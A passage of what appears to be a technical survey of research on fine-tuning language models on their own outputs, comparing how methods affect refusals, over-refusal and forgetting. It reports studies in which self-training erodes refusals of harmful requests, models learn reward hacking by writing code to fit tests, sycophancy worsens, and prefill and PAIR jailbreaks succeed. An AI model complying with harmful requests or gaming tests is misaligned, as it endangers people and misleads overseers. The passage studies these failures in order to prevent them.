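ThinkSafe was safer than GRPO and took about a seventh of the time. But GRPO sampled its fresh data without the refusal instruction, so it relied on refusals the weakened model still produced unaided. The comparison therefore doesn't show that saved data is better than fresh data for safety. On-policy self-distillation, which used both fresh samples and the instruction, was about as safe as ThinkSafe, so the instruction seems to have mattered more than fresh samples on this model.

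The variant closed most of the reasoning gap between ThinkSafe and the online methods while using saved text. Some of the advantage that researchers attribute to fresh samples may therefore come from learning full probabilities. The result comes from one small model, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs.

### Fixed traces against fresh samples

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared a rerun of ThinkSafe, which trained on saved text, with its own method, OPSA, which used fresh samples. Both used the same prompts, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and updated all the weights. Over-refusal here is the average of XSTest and the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, and the reasoning score includes programming. The last three columns give the ThinkSafe result first, then the OPSA result.

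| Model | Harmful answers before training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 | 19.0 / 15.4 | 14.8 / 6.4 | 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 | 13.8 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 11.9 | 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 8.1 / 6.2 | 83.3 / 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 | 42.0 / 32.3 | 13.9 / 6.3 | 57.6 / 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 | 10.0 / 8.8 | 8.0 / 4.1 | 71.1 / 71.8 |

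Fresh samples came with fewer harmful answers than fixed traces in four of the five models and better reasoning in all five. On the 8B models, though, the safety differences were small, and fixed traces alone removed most of the harmful answers.

The rerun also showed that ThinkSafe training made the models refuse more harmless prompts, a problem XSTest had mostly missed. Their refusal rate on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts rose from at most 0.5% to between 7.6% and 27.0%. OPSA reduced this rate in four models but raised it from 7.6% to 20.8% in Qwen3-1.7B.

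Besides OPSA's token-by-token scoring, the two methods differ in how they treat harmless prompts. OPSA's teacher is instructed to answer helpfully and not refuse, whereas ThinkSafe uses the model's ordinary answers. That instruction could account for much of OPSA's lower over-refusal. The tests also cut off maths answers at 4,096 tokens, which could penalise a model that reasons for longer.

The choice of refusal instruction made a larger difference than the choice between fixed and fresh data. In a smaller experiment with 96 harmful prompts, OPSA with a weak instruction left Qwen3-0.6B giving harmful answers to 73% of HarmBench requests. With the strictest of the three instructions tested, the rate was 5%. In the main comparison, the fixed-data and fresh-data methods differed by about three points on the same test. The team had compared candidate instructions on HarmBench, so the figures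 may make the strict instruction look more effective than it is.

OPSA's clearest gain was against prefill attacks, which insert a compliant opening into the model's reasoning. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, these attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time after ThinkSafe and 0.4% after OPSA. This fits the idea that fresh samples let the teacher correct the early tokens that steer a response toward compliance or refusal. Against PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites a request until it works, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

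### A model's own safety data against another model's

Training on some external safety data makes models less safe. Lee and colleagues trained the same models on SafeChain's original responses, which came from a larger DeepSeek model. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 26.0% to 38.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 25.8% to 42.0% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-8B's rate also rose in the OPSA experiments, from 27.3% to 34.0%.

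ThinkSafe and SafeChain differ in more than which model wrote the training responses. ThinkSafe told its model to refuse, whereas SafeChain kept prompts for which the teacher's answers were all safe without such an instruction. Over-refusal stayed low after SafeChain training, so the models may have learned from the responses to answer carefully instead of declining.

Better external data can also reduce harmful answers more than a model's own data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B gave harmful answers 14.1% of the time after training on STAR-1, compared with 24.9% after ThinkSafe. However, the STAR-1 model over-refused more often (12.0% against 1.6%) and scored about three points lower on reasoning.

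Lee and colleagues controlled for more of these differences by swapping data between two models. Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B each generated safety data under the refusal instruction, then trained on the other's data. Qwen's data lowered the DeepSeek model's safety average, where lower is safer, by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 for the DeepSeek model's own data. Reasoning scores fell for both models after the swap, by 22.6 points for Qwen. A similar swap between 7- and 8-billion-parameter models also damaged reasoning in both. Training on its own text therefore protected a model's reasoning, but a model that was weak at refusing became safer when trained on data from one that refused better.

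*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SInternal, a method that trains a model to judge answers instead of writing refusals. The model answers each prompt eight times, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 critiques selected answers and judges each safe or unsafe. The model then learns to produce these critiques and verdicts. It gives fewer harmful answers afterwards, although it never trains on refusing.

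In the swap, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B were trained on critiques of their own answers or each other's. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and Fortress, another jailbreak benchmark.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | Fortress | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 44.7 | 51.2 | 48.4 |
| 8B, critiques of its own answers | 1.6 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
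| 8B, critiques of the 7B model's answers | 3.8 | 20.4 | 19.6 |
| 7B, before training | 50.2 | 39.0 | 56.0 |
| 7B, critiques of its own answers | 7.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| 7B, critiques of the 8B model's answers | 9.6 | 27.4 | 27.6 |

Critiques of a model's own answers worked better than critiques of the other model's answers in all six comparisons, by 1.8 to 6.0 points. But on WildJailbreak, the latter still produced about 83% of the improvement in both cases. The two models learned from the same DeepSeek teacher, so their answers may be fairly similar, and a swap between less similar models could show a larger gap.

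This swap holds the critic constant and changes only whose answers it judges. The result suggests that a model benefits from seeing its own mistakes. It doesn't show that self-written training text is safer, because Claude wrote the text that the models learned to produce in both conditions. Claude's critiques seem to have mattered at least as much as the source of the answers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the critiques and kept only the verdicts, a 14-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 6.8% to 22.4%.

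## When self-training wears refusal away

The self-distillation methods that strengthened refusals kept the teacher frozen and told it to refuse. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, removed both safeguards. In their recursive self-distillation, each updated model became the next teacher and received an innocuous remark instead of an instruction. Models that refused at first ended up answering most harmful requests.

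### Twenty requests and a one-word cue

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 20 harmful requests about weapons, violence, crime, hacking and self-harm, and the team trained Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B on them. Each training step used one request and one answer.

1. The current model writes an answer. In the on-policy version it sees only the request, and in the off-policy version it also sees the cue.
2. A copy of the same model, which does see the cue, gives its probabilities for every token of that answer. In the on-policy version the cue comes after the student's answer, as if a user had replied to it.
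3. One gradient step moves the model, without the cue, toward the copy's probabilities.
4. The updated model becomes the new teacher, and training moves to the next request.

With $f$ for the cue and $\bar\theta$ for the current weights held constant during the step, the on-policy loss at each token is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

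The off-policy loss swaps the two distributions.

The main cues were "Excellent" and "I like Owls". Adding either one to a prompt did not make the starting models comply with harmful requests more often, and sometimes made them comply less. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", served as a control.

Qwen3 gave short refusals to nearly all of the 20 requests. Phi-4 more often offered something harmless instead, such as advice on protecting one's own accounts. A few of its answers were borderline. For example, when asked how to hide evidence of a crime, it gave general tips on privacy and encryption. The paper calls all the starting answers safe, which is fair for Qwen3 but a little generous for Phi-4.

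### Compliance after recursive training

On SORRY-Bench, off-policy training with "Excellent" raised compliance from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. On-policy training raised it to between 47% and 57% across the two models. With "I like Owls", compliance reached 89% for Phi-4 off-policy and 73% for Qwen3 on-policy. With the control cue, it fell or stayed about level. None of the benchmark questions were in the training set. Scores on GSM8K and on IFEval's instruction-following test didn't drop, so a developer who checked only those abilities would have missed the rise in compliance.

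Two further runs show that the rise in compliance depends on repeatedly updating the teacher. In one, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran ordinary SFT on the 20 answers that the starting model had written with "Excellent" in its context, and compliance fell slightly. In the other, they ran off-policy distillation with the teacher frozen at the starting model, and compliance didn't rise. So training on a fixed set of self-written refusals was harmless here, even though the model had written them under the same cue.

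These are close to worst-case figures. For each condition, the team excluded models whose output was garbled more than 5% of the time, then picked the epoch with the highest combined compliance on a held-out set of questions. The control's checkpoints were chosen the same way, so selection can't explain why the cues differ, but a developer who stopped training at an arbitrary point might see a much smaller rise. The main results average three seeds. Several of the paper's other figures use three seeds for generating answers from one trained model, and if the main results do too, the reported spread is a poor measure of how much results would vary between training runs.

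I wouldn't conclude from the main results that on-policy training is much safer than off-policy. The off-policy runs used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with no limit on gradient size, while the on-policy runs with "Excellent" used $2\times10^{-6}$ or $3\times10^{-6}$ with a limit. The on-policy runs also took 600 to 1,000 updates to reach the chosen checkpoint, compared with 80 to 120 for the off-policy runs. In a later run on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, on-policy training of Phi-4 at $10^{-5}$, without the limit, reached 98%.

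The effect was larger in larger models. Across six sizes of Qwen3, compliance fell slightly in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, but rose in the 32-billion-parameter model by 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. The team attributes this to larger models responding more strongly to their prompts, so that the cue shifts the teacher further. The team describes the growth as steady, but the 14B model's compliance rose by 66 points on SORRY-Bench in the main runs. Both models scored near the top of the scale, so that benchmark can't distinguish them.

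### How a small shift could compound

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer, and that these changes build up with each round. They measured the KL divergence between the trained Qwen3 model and its starting point at each token position and found most of it at the start of the answer, as the shallow-safety account predicts.

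The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a stock refusal 99% of the time and in some other way 1% of the time, and suppose the cue multiplies the odds of another opening by 1.5. The teacher then opens differently about 1.5% of the time. If the student learns this perfectly and becomes the next teacher, the same cue multiplies the odds again. After $n$ rounds, the probability $p_n$ of another opening satisfies

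$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = 1.5^{\,n}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

| Rounds | Updated teacher | Frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 7% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 37% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 82% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 97% | 1.5% |

With a frozen teacher, the student reaches 1.5% and stops there, as in the team's control run. A cue that favours refusal would multiply the odds of the other openings by less than one, so they would eventually disappear.

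I framed the choice as one between openings, not between refusing and complying, because the cues didn't raise compliance in the starting models. If compounding is the right account, unfamiliar openings may become more common first, with most of them still leading to safe answers. Harmful answers would become common only later, when the stock refusal no longer protects the model. This is a guess, and the illustration also assumes that the cue has an equally strong effect in every round, which nobody has measured.

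The large divergence at the opening tokens gives the explanation only limited support, because a model that goes from refusing to complying has to start its answers differently, whatever caused the change. A better test would leave the first few tokens out of the loss, or keep the model's predictions for them close to the starting model's, and check whether compliance still rises. The team presents its explanation as a hypothesis and leaves open which properties of a cue trigger the process.

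Training for longer eventually ruins the model. Its answers become repetitive or garbled, and sometimes just echo the cue.

### Friendly users and harmless prompts

A fixed one-word cue is artificial, so the team replaced it with comments from a user simulated by Qwen3 8B. One version of the user was an enthusiastic learner, and the other valued practical usefulness. Both had instructions to accept refusals and never push for more detail. In the on-policy runs, the user praised the model's answer. In the off-policy runs, the user stated a preference before the model replied, such as a preference for clear explanations. Qwen3 14B's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to as much as 55% on-policy and 64% off-policy.

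The on-policy feedback was benign only at the start. The simulated user had to be positive about whatever the model wrote, so it praised the first refusals and would have praised later harmful answers just as warmly, as the paper acknowledges. This praise doesn't explain how the drift began, since the first comments all approved of refusals, but it could have sped up the drift once some answers were harmful.

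The team also mixed harmless requests into the set of 20 training prompts and, separately, trained on harmless prompts alone, choosing those they estimated would weaken refusals most. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench in per cent, with "Excellent" as the cue.

| Training prompts | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31 | 31 | 26 | 26 |
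| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88 | 49 | 99 | 79 |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 84 | 48 | 94 | 98 |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 72 | 14 | 90 | 75 |
| Harmless, estimated most damaging | 83 | 53 | 70 | 70 |
| Harmless, estimated least damaging | 28 | 23 | 55 | 47 |

In three of the four cases, a few harmful requests in a mostly harmless set were enough to cause a large rise. This matters to anyone who distils on real user traffic, which is bound to contain some harmful requests. The paper's claim that the mixtures did less damage than harmful prompts alone holds only for Qwen3. On Phi-4, two of the three mixtures matched or exceeded the 94% from off-policy training on harmful prompts alone, and all three did more damage than on-policy training on those prompts. The settings differed between runs, and each mixture result comes from a single trained model.

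The harmless prompts chosen for damage show that no individual training prompt needs to look dangerous. The resulting models were less useful to an attacker than their compliance suggests, though. On StrongREJECT, which gives credit only for specific and convincing help, the off-policy versions scored 24% for Qwen3 and 21% for Phi-4, and the on-policy Qwen3 model showed no statistically significant rise. (Qwen3 14B was also the judge for StrongREJECT, so in part it graded answers from its own descendants.)

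According to the paper, harmless prompts generated at random did not cause the effect in preliminary tests. This seems inconsistent with the table's last row, where 200 off-policy updates doubled Phi-4's compliance even though they used the 20 prompts that the team's method scored as least likely to weaken refusals. Random harmless prompts are unlikely to be safer than those. The preliminary tests may have been shorter, or may have covered Phi-4 less thoroughly than Qwen3, for which the two findings agree.

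### How much applies to self-distillation on a task

Using self-distillation to teach a model chemistry or tool use is quite different from these experiments. The right-hand column describes demonstration-conditioned self-distillation with a single round of training on one task.

| | Recursive self-distillation with a cue | Ordinary self-distillation on a task |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | The same 20 requests, repeated; mostly harmful in the main runs | Questions from the task |
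| What only the teacher sees | A remark with no information about the request | A worked answer |
| Teacher's weights | Those of the current student, at every step | Frozen, or following the student slowly |
| Purpose of the update | None | Better answers on the task |
| Reported checkpoint | The most compliant | The best on the task |
| Refusals measured? | Yes | No |

The cue's lack of information may be the most important difference. In ordinary self-distillation, the extra context is meant to improve the model's answers, and feedback on an earlier attempt typically does so, according to *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026). As the student learns the task, a worked answer should give the teacher less and less information that the student lacks, so the updates should shrink. The cue "Excellent" contains no task information to learn, so the student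 never closes the gap with the cued teacher. This argument covers only the task content of the demonstration. A worked answer can also shift the teacher's style or opening words, and that shift could persist.

So the compliance rates of 90% and above shouldn't be assumed to apply to task training, and the frozen-teacher run suggests that a single round from a fixed teacher poses little of this risk. In the illustration, a moving-average teacher, which lags behind the student, would slow the compounding without stopping it, but the team tested only a frozen teacher and one that updated at every step. They list as an open question whether refusals erode when engineers use recursive self-distillation to improve a skill such as coding, which is the case that matters most in practice.

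Recursive self-training doesn't have to weaken refusals if the teacher gives the right signal. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), the student answers a harmful request disguised by an attack, while the teacher sees the plain request, which it normally refuses. The teacher can also be told that the request is harmful. It is updated only after each iteration, and a second term in the loss limits drift on harmless prompts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments had no such term. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* reports that OPSA's updates were concentrated near the early tokens that decide whether the model complies. Self-distillation seems to have both its helpful and harmful effects at these tokens.

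### Rewards for solving the task

Self-training can also erode refusals without any cue, when the model's answers are checked only for whether they solve the task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems, solves them and learns by RL from the results. All four became less safe on every benchmark. On HarmBench, the 7-billion-parameter coding model's share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 63.5%.

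The safety loss was far worse on requests close to the skill being trained. On RedCode-Gen, which asks for harmful code, the same model's refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, and the 14-billion-parameter version's fell from 32.5% to 5.0%. Training with correctness rewards does seem to preserve safety less well on tasks that border on dangerous material.

Shao and colleagues then collected every correctly solved problem from the self-play and used the data for ordinary SFT on the 7-billion-parameter starting model. They had inspected the data and found only coding tasks, with nothing explicitly harmful. The safe rate on HarmBench fell by 18 points to 52.25%, compared with a 7-point drop for RL. This is one of the few direct measurements of safety after SFT on a model's own correct answers, and it is evidence against the idea that self-written text protects refusals.

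The result also conflicts with *Retaining by Doing*, where SFT on answers saved from an RL run forgot only slightly more than RL itself. That earlier result was an average over skills and safety, so it could have hidden a loss of refusals. Alternatively, the SFT run here may have trained the model harder. Shao and colleagues call their test preliminary, and their starting model wasn't a safety-tuned chat model, so what little refusal it had may have been easy to lose.

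Self-training can also weaken refusal in chat models that start out refusing reliably. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, ran 500 steps of self-training on three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using Absolute-Zero and a second RL method that rewards only task performance. Refusal rates on AdvBench began at 96% to 99%, fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps and settled at around 70% to 75%. Both methods train on fresh samples, so fresh samples alone don't guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests over a long run.

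### When the best-scoring answer is the harmful one

A check that ranks answers can be worse for safety than one that ignores safety. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) considers a model that writes $k$ answers to a prompt and trains on the one with the highest score. It proves that this selection raises the rate of bad answers if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, and lowers it if they are less likely to be. When selection raises the rate, a larger $k$ raises it further.

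Suppose the task set includes some harmful requests, the model complies with them 10% of the time, and the score measures helpfulness, so any compliant answer beats a refusal. With five samples per request, the selected answer complies 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$). If the model learns that rate and the engineer repeats the procedure, the selected answer complies 93% of the time. If the score ranked refusals higher instead, the selected answer in the first round would comply only when all five samples did, or about once in 100,000 harmful requests.

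In Africa and Mani's experiments, selection explained less than the theorem might suggest. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in controlled ways, then trained them on their own outputs with seven methods, most of which select or revise answers. Sycophancy, here agreement with a user's wrong arithmetic, usually got worse, improving in only 12% to 42% of runs depending on the method. Cheating on the stated goal of a task usually became rarer, with improvement in 80% of runs for two of the methods. Much of that improvement also appeared when the models trained on their own answers without selection. None of the four kinds of misbehaviour was a failure to refuse, so the study is best read as evidence that self-training can strengthen or weaken a bad habit.

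### Clean answers with traces of a bad prompt

Filtering out every bad answer may not make self-generated data safe if the prompt used to generate it encouraged bad behavior. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout had GPT-4o-mini solve coding problems under a system prompt that encouraged it to cheat by writing code to fit the tests. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only the honest solutions. After one round of training on these solutions without the system prompt, both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o cheated more often.

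The final set had only 146 examples, and the researchers checked many by hand, removing two or three cheats that the automatic judge had missed. The reasoning in the remaining examples likely explains the effect. Half of it mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, so the models may have learned to think about the tests even though the answers they trained on were honest. The effect also depended on how often a model cheated before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheated often at first and less after the same training. But every model cheated more when trained without the system prompt than when trained on the same kind of data with the prompt left in.

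ThinkSafe uses a similar transfer in the opposite direction, with an instruction to refuse that the engineers later remove. "Excellent" differs from both because it doesn't ask for anything, which may be why one round of SFT on answers written under it did no damage.

The problem is harder to filter out in reasoning models. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studies models that, after training on harmless reasoning problems, use their reasoning to justify answering harmful requests. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data brought the success rate of harmful requests back down. But about 37% of the resulting model's safe answers still contained such a justification in the reasoning before the model declined. A filter that checks only final answers would keep all of these, and the next round of self-training would teach the model the justification along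 with the refusal.

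## Authorship, low perplexity or a gentler update

Training a model on its own text has preserved refusals in some experiments and weakened them in others, so authorship can't be the only factor. A model's own answers usually also have low perplexity, and low-perplexity text produces smaller updates. Authorship, low perplexity or smaller updates could explain the benefit, and each would lead to different advice. If authorship matters, engineers may need to sample answers from the model. If low perplexity is enough, they could remove the high-perplexity parts of human answers instead. If smaller updates are enough, they could keep the human answers and limit how much training changes the model.

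### How surprising the reference answers are

The perplexity of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives every token in a text the same probability $p$, the text's perplexity is $1/p$. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, measured perplexity for Llama 3 8B Instruct on two training sets, MBPP (short Python problems) and MATH. To get the model's own answers, they sampled many per problem and kept the correct ones.

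| Training answers | MBPP | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 4.83 | 2.45 |
| Reference answers, rewritten by the model | 1.69 | 2.11 |
| The model's own correct answers | 1.16 | 1.34 |

A perplexity of 4.83 corresponds to a probability of about 21% per token, and 1.16 to about 86%. The gradient of the loss with respect to a training token's logit has a magnitude of one minus the token's probability. If every token had the same probability, that magnitude would fall from 0.79 to 0.14.

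The table may help explain why answer rewriting protected refusals least on maths. Rewriting cut perplexity by almost two thirds on MBPP but only from 2.45 to 2.11 on MATH. In one MATH example, perplexity over the first 20 tokens varied about as much in the rewritten answer as in the reference (variance 2.31 against 2.04). It hardly varied in the model's own answer (0.04). Refusals depend heavily on opening tokens, so a predictable opening could matter more than low average perplexity. But Yang and colleagues used a different maths dataset and an older Llama, so the connection is only suggestive.

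### Masking the surprising tokens

To separate perplexity from authorship, Wu and colleagues kept the reference answers but excluded every token with a perplexity above 2.5 from the loss. These are the tokens to which the starting model gave a probability below 40%, and they make up roughly a quarter of the text. The model still trains on someone else's answers, but only on tokens it could easily have written itself.

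They trained with LoRA and measured the percentage change from each model's starting scores. Each cell in the table gives the average change on four other tasks, then the change on the trained task.

| Model and task | Reference answers | Rewritten answers | Own correct answers | Masked reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −38.2 / −21.8 | −3.2 / −4.7 | −8.1 / +5.7 | +0.4 / 0.0 |
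| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −36.7 / −22.8 | −14.1 / −28.8 | −1.7 / +9.1 | −2.9 / +7.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −34.7 / −2.2 | −5.3 / −9.6 | +3.1 / +1.6 | −0.2 / +3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −14.1 / −17.8 | −1.1 / +4.8 | +0.3 / +9.6 | −0.3 / +6.4 |

Masking came close to self-written data on retention in every case and did better in one. Self-written answers usually taught the task slightly better. Preparing the data took 5 to 8 minutes of GPU time with masking, compared with 12 hours to more than two days for sampling and checking self-written answers. The team also trained Llama 3 on MBPP answers from several models, including GPT-4o, and found that answers with higher perplexity tended to cause more forgetting. These results are good evidence that a model doesn't have to write its own training answers to keep its skills.

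The evidence that perplexity is what matters is weaker. In a control on Gemma, masking a random quarter of the tokens reduced the performance loss on other tasks from 38.2% to 8.6%. Masking the quarter with the lowest perplexity, which leaves every high-perplexity token in the training data, reduced it to 7.9%. Masking the quarter with the highest perplexity did best and was the only version that didn't harm the target task. But most of the improvement in retention came from masking any quarter of the tokens, which the perplexity explanation doesn't predict.

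The tasks also gave the models little to learn. Plain SFT on the reference answers made both models worse at the tasks they were trained on. Llama's 3.2% gain with masking is about seven more problems solved out of 378. In one run with a KL penalty, the reported weight change rounded to zero but the score still rose by 2.2%, so gains of this size may be noise. A method that barely changes the model would do very well in such a test.

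Masking would be harder to use well when training is meant to teach new knowledge, because some surprising tokens reflect style but others contain the facts to be learned. In a medical example from *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model gave a low probability to the number in a conversion factor between drugs. Masking that token would leave out a fact that a medical model needs to learn.

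### A refusal test with nothing to protect

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues measured safety by giving the MBPP-trained models harmful requests from AdvBench and having GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Gemma refused 98.5% of the requests before training, 98.8% after plain SFT and 98.7% after training with masking. Since plain SFT didn't erode safety, the test can't show whether masking prevents such erosion.

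The researchers conclude that coding data may not affect refusals even when a model forgets much else, but their own table gives reason to doubt this. The plainly trained models in the safety test had lost only 1.6% to 1.7% on other tasks, compared with 35% to 38% in the main results. Llama's figure matches a run at a learning rate 200 times lower than the main one, so the team seems to have tested refusals on gently trained models that had forgotten almost nothing. Coding data may still be fairly harmless, since Yang and colleagues also saw only a small fall in refusals after training on it.

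LookAhead Tuning comes closer to testing the perplexity explanation on refusals. Starting answers with a predictable sentence preserved about as many refusals as fully rewriting them, which suggests that self-authorship isn't necessary for preserving refusals either. However, the method changes the prompt as well as the answer.

### Lowering the learning rate

The third explanation, a gentler update, requires no change to the data. When Wu and colleagues lowered the learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $10^{-7}$, plain SFT on the MBPP reference answers reduced Llama's performance on other tasks by 1.6% instead of 34.7%, and Gemma's by 4.7% instead of 38.2%. They stress that some forgetting remained and that masking worked at every rate they tried. Still, the lower rate alone removed about 95% of the forgetting for Llama and 88% for Gemma, and neither model did worse on MBPP than it had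 at the higher rate.

Lin and colleagues tested the same idea on MedCalc, where models have more to learn. The task is to calculate clinical scores from patient notes, and most open models do it poorly. The table shows average results for three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. General skills are instruction-following, grade-school maths and coding. The team also proposes a softer alternative to masking, in which each token's weight rises with its current probability.

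| Training | Learning rate | MedCalc | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| Surprising tokens down-weighted | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| Plain SFT | $10^{-6}$ | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| Surprising tokens down-weighted | $10^{-6}$ | 50.1% | 71.7% |

Cutting the learning rate to a fifth lowered the medical task score by 2.4 points but prevented 31 points of loss in general skill. Down-weighting surprising tokens at the higher rate prevented 12 points of loss, so the learning rate mattered more than the surprising tokens in this comparison.

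The two are related, however. Lin and colleagues derive a bound on how much a model's general performance can deteriorate when training improves the target task by a fixed amount $\Delta$:

$$\text{deterioration}\le k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the effective size of each step, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants for a given model and dataset. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the bound allows some forgetting at any learning rate. In a companion result, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the expected number of low-probability tokens per example. A dataset with a quarter as many of these tokens could then use steps twice as large for the same forgetting. Self-written text has few of them, so its main benefit may be that engineers can train faster before damage occurs. These are upper limits under simplifying assumptions, and actual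 forgetting can be well below them.

### Why small steps forget less

The distance the weights move during training is, on its own, a poor predictor of forgetting. On Gemma, Wu and colleagues found that training on rewritten MBPP answers moved the LoRA weights slightly further than training on reference answers did (5.78 against 5.69), yet lowered performance on other tasks by only 3% instead of 38%. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* tracked several measures of weight change and the loss on the new task during training, and none clearly separated the runs with severe forgetting from the rest.

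Rofin, Varre and Flammarion offer a better explanation in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026). They trained four 1-billion-parameter models on a dialogue dataset at a range of learning rates and compared the models at equal training loss. Those trained at higher rates did worse on six general tasks, and their internal representations had rotated further from the starting model's.

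To see why, the researchers measured loss and rotation at points along individual gradient steps. Rotation grows in proportion to the length of the step, but each increase in length lowers the loss by less than the one before. For example, a short step might lower the loss by 1 unit and rotate the representations by 1 unit, while a step twice as long lowers the loss by 1.5 units and rotates them by 2. Lowering the loss by 3 units would then take three short steps, with 3 units of rotation in total, or two long steps, with 4.

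Most of the difference appeared early in training, which fits the finding by Qi, Panda and colleagues that learning-rate warm-up alone prevented most of the safety loss on Samsum. That finding is the most direct evidence that a gentler update can protect refusals without any self-written text, whereas Rofin and colleagues measured only general abilities.

Low learning rates don't make learning free. In Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, plain SFT at $10^{-6}$ taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a synthetic maths task almost perfectly, raising its score from 18.4% to 93.0%. Its average on general tests fell from 57.1% to 49.6%. The team's own method reached 93.6% on the task and kept the general average at 53.3%. It first runs ordinary SFT to get a reference model, then starts again from the original and trains toward a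 target partway between the current model and that reference:

$$q=\mathrm{softmax}\big((1-\alpha)z_\theta+\alpha z_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

where $z$ stands for a model's scores for the possible next tokens. With the team's settings, $\alpha=0.5$ and five rounds, a model that fitted each target exactly would close 97% of the gap to the SFT model on the training prompts. It would give almost the same answers there as a model that forgot far more elsewhere. The method uses the fixed dataset throughout, so the gain in retention owes nothing to self-written answers. The evaluation contains no refusal test.

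A lower learning rate can make the loss of instruction-following worse. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one epoch at each of two rates. Instruction-following fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at $5\times10^{-5}$, but to 40.5% at $10^{-5}$, where the model also improved less at competition maths. A second epoch at the lower rate closed most of the maths gap but left instruction-following at 41.6%. Because this was a pretrained model rather than a safety-trained chat model, the result may have little bearing on refusals, but it does show that a lower rate isn't always safer.

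### Retuned SFT against on-policy methods

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach) examines how much of the reported gap between SFT and on-policy methods comes from aggressive SFT settings. It first trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the tool-use task from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. With a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64, SFT scored 67.35% on tool use and 54.26% on six benchmarks of older skills. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16, it scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and 9.27 points higher on the older skills.

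They then reran four cases from *Retaining by Doing* in which SFT had caused severe forgetting. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on five other tests, in percentage points.

| Model and task | SFT, original settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
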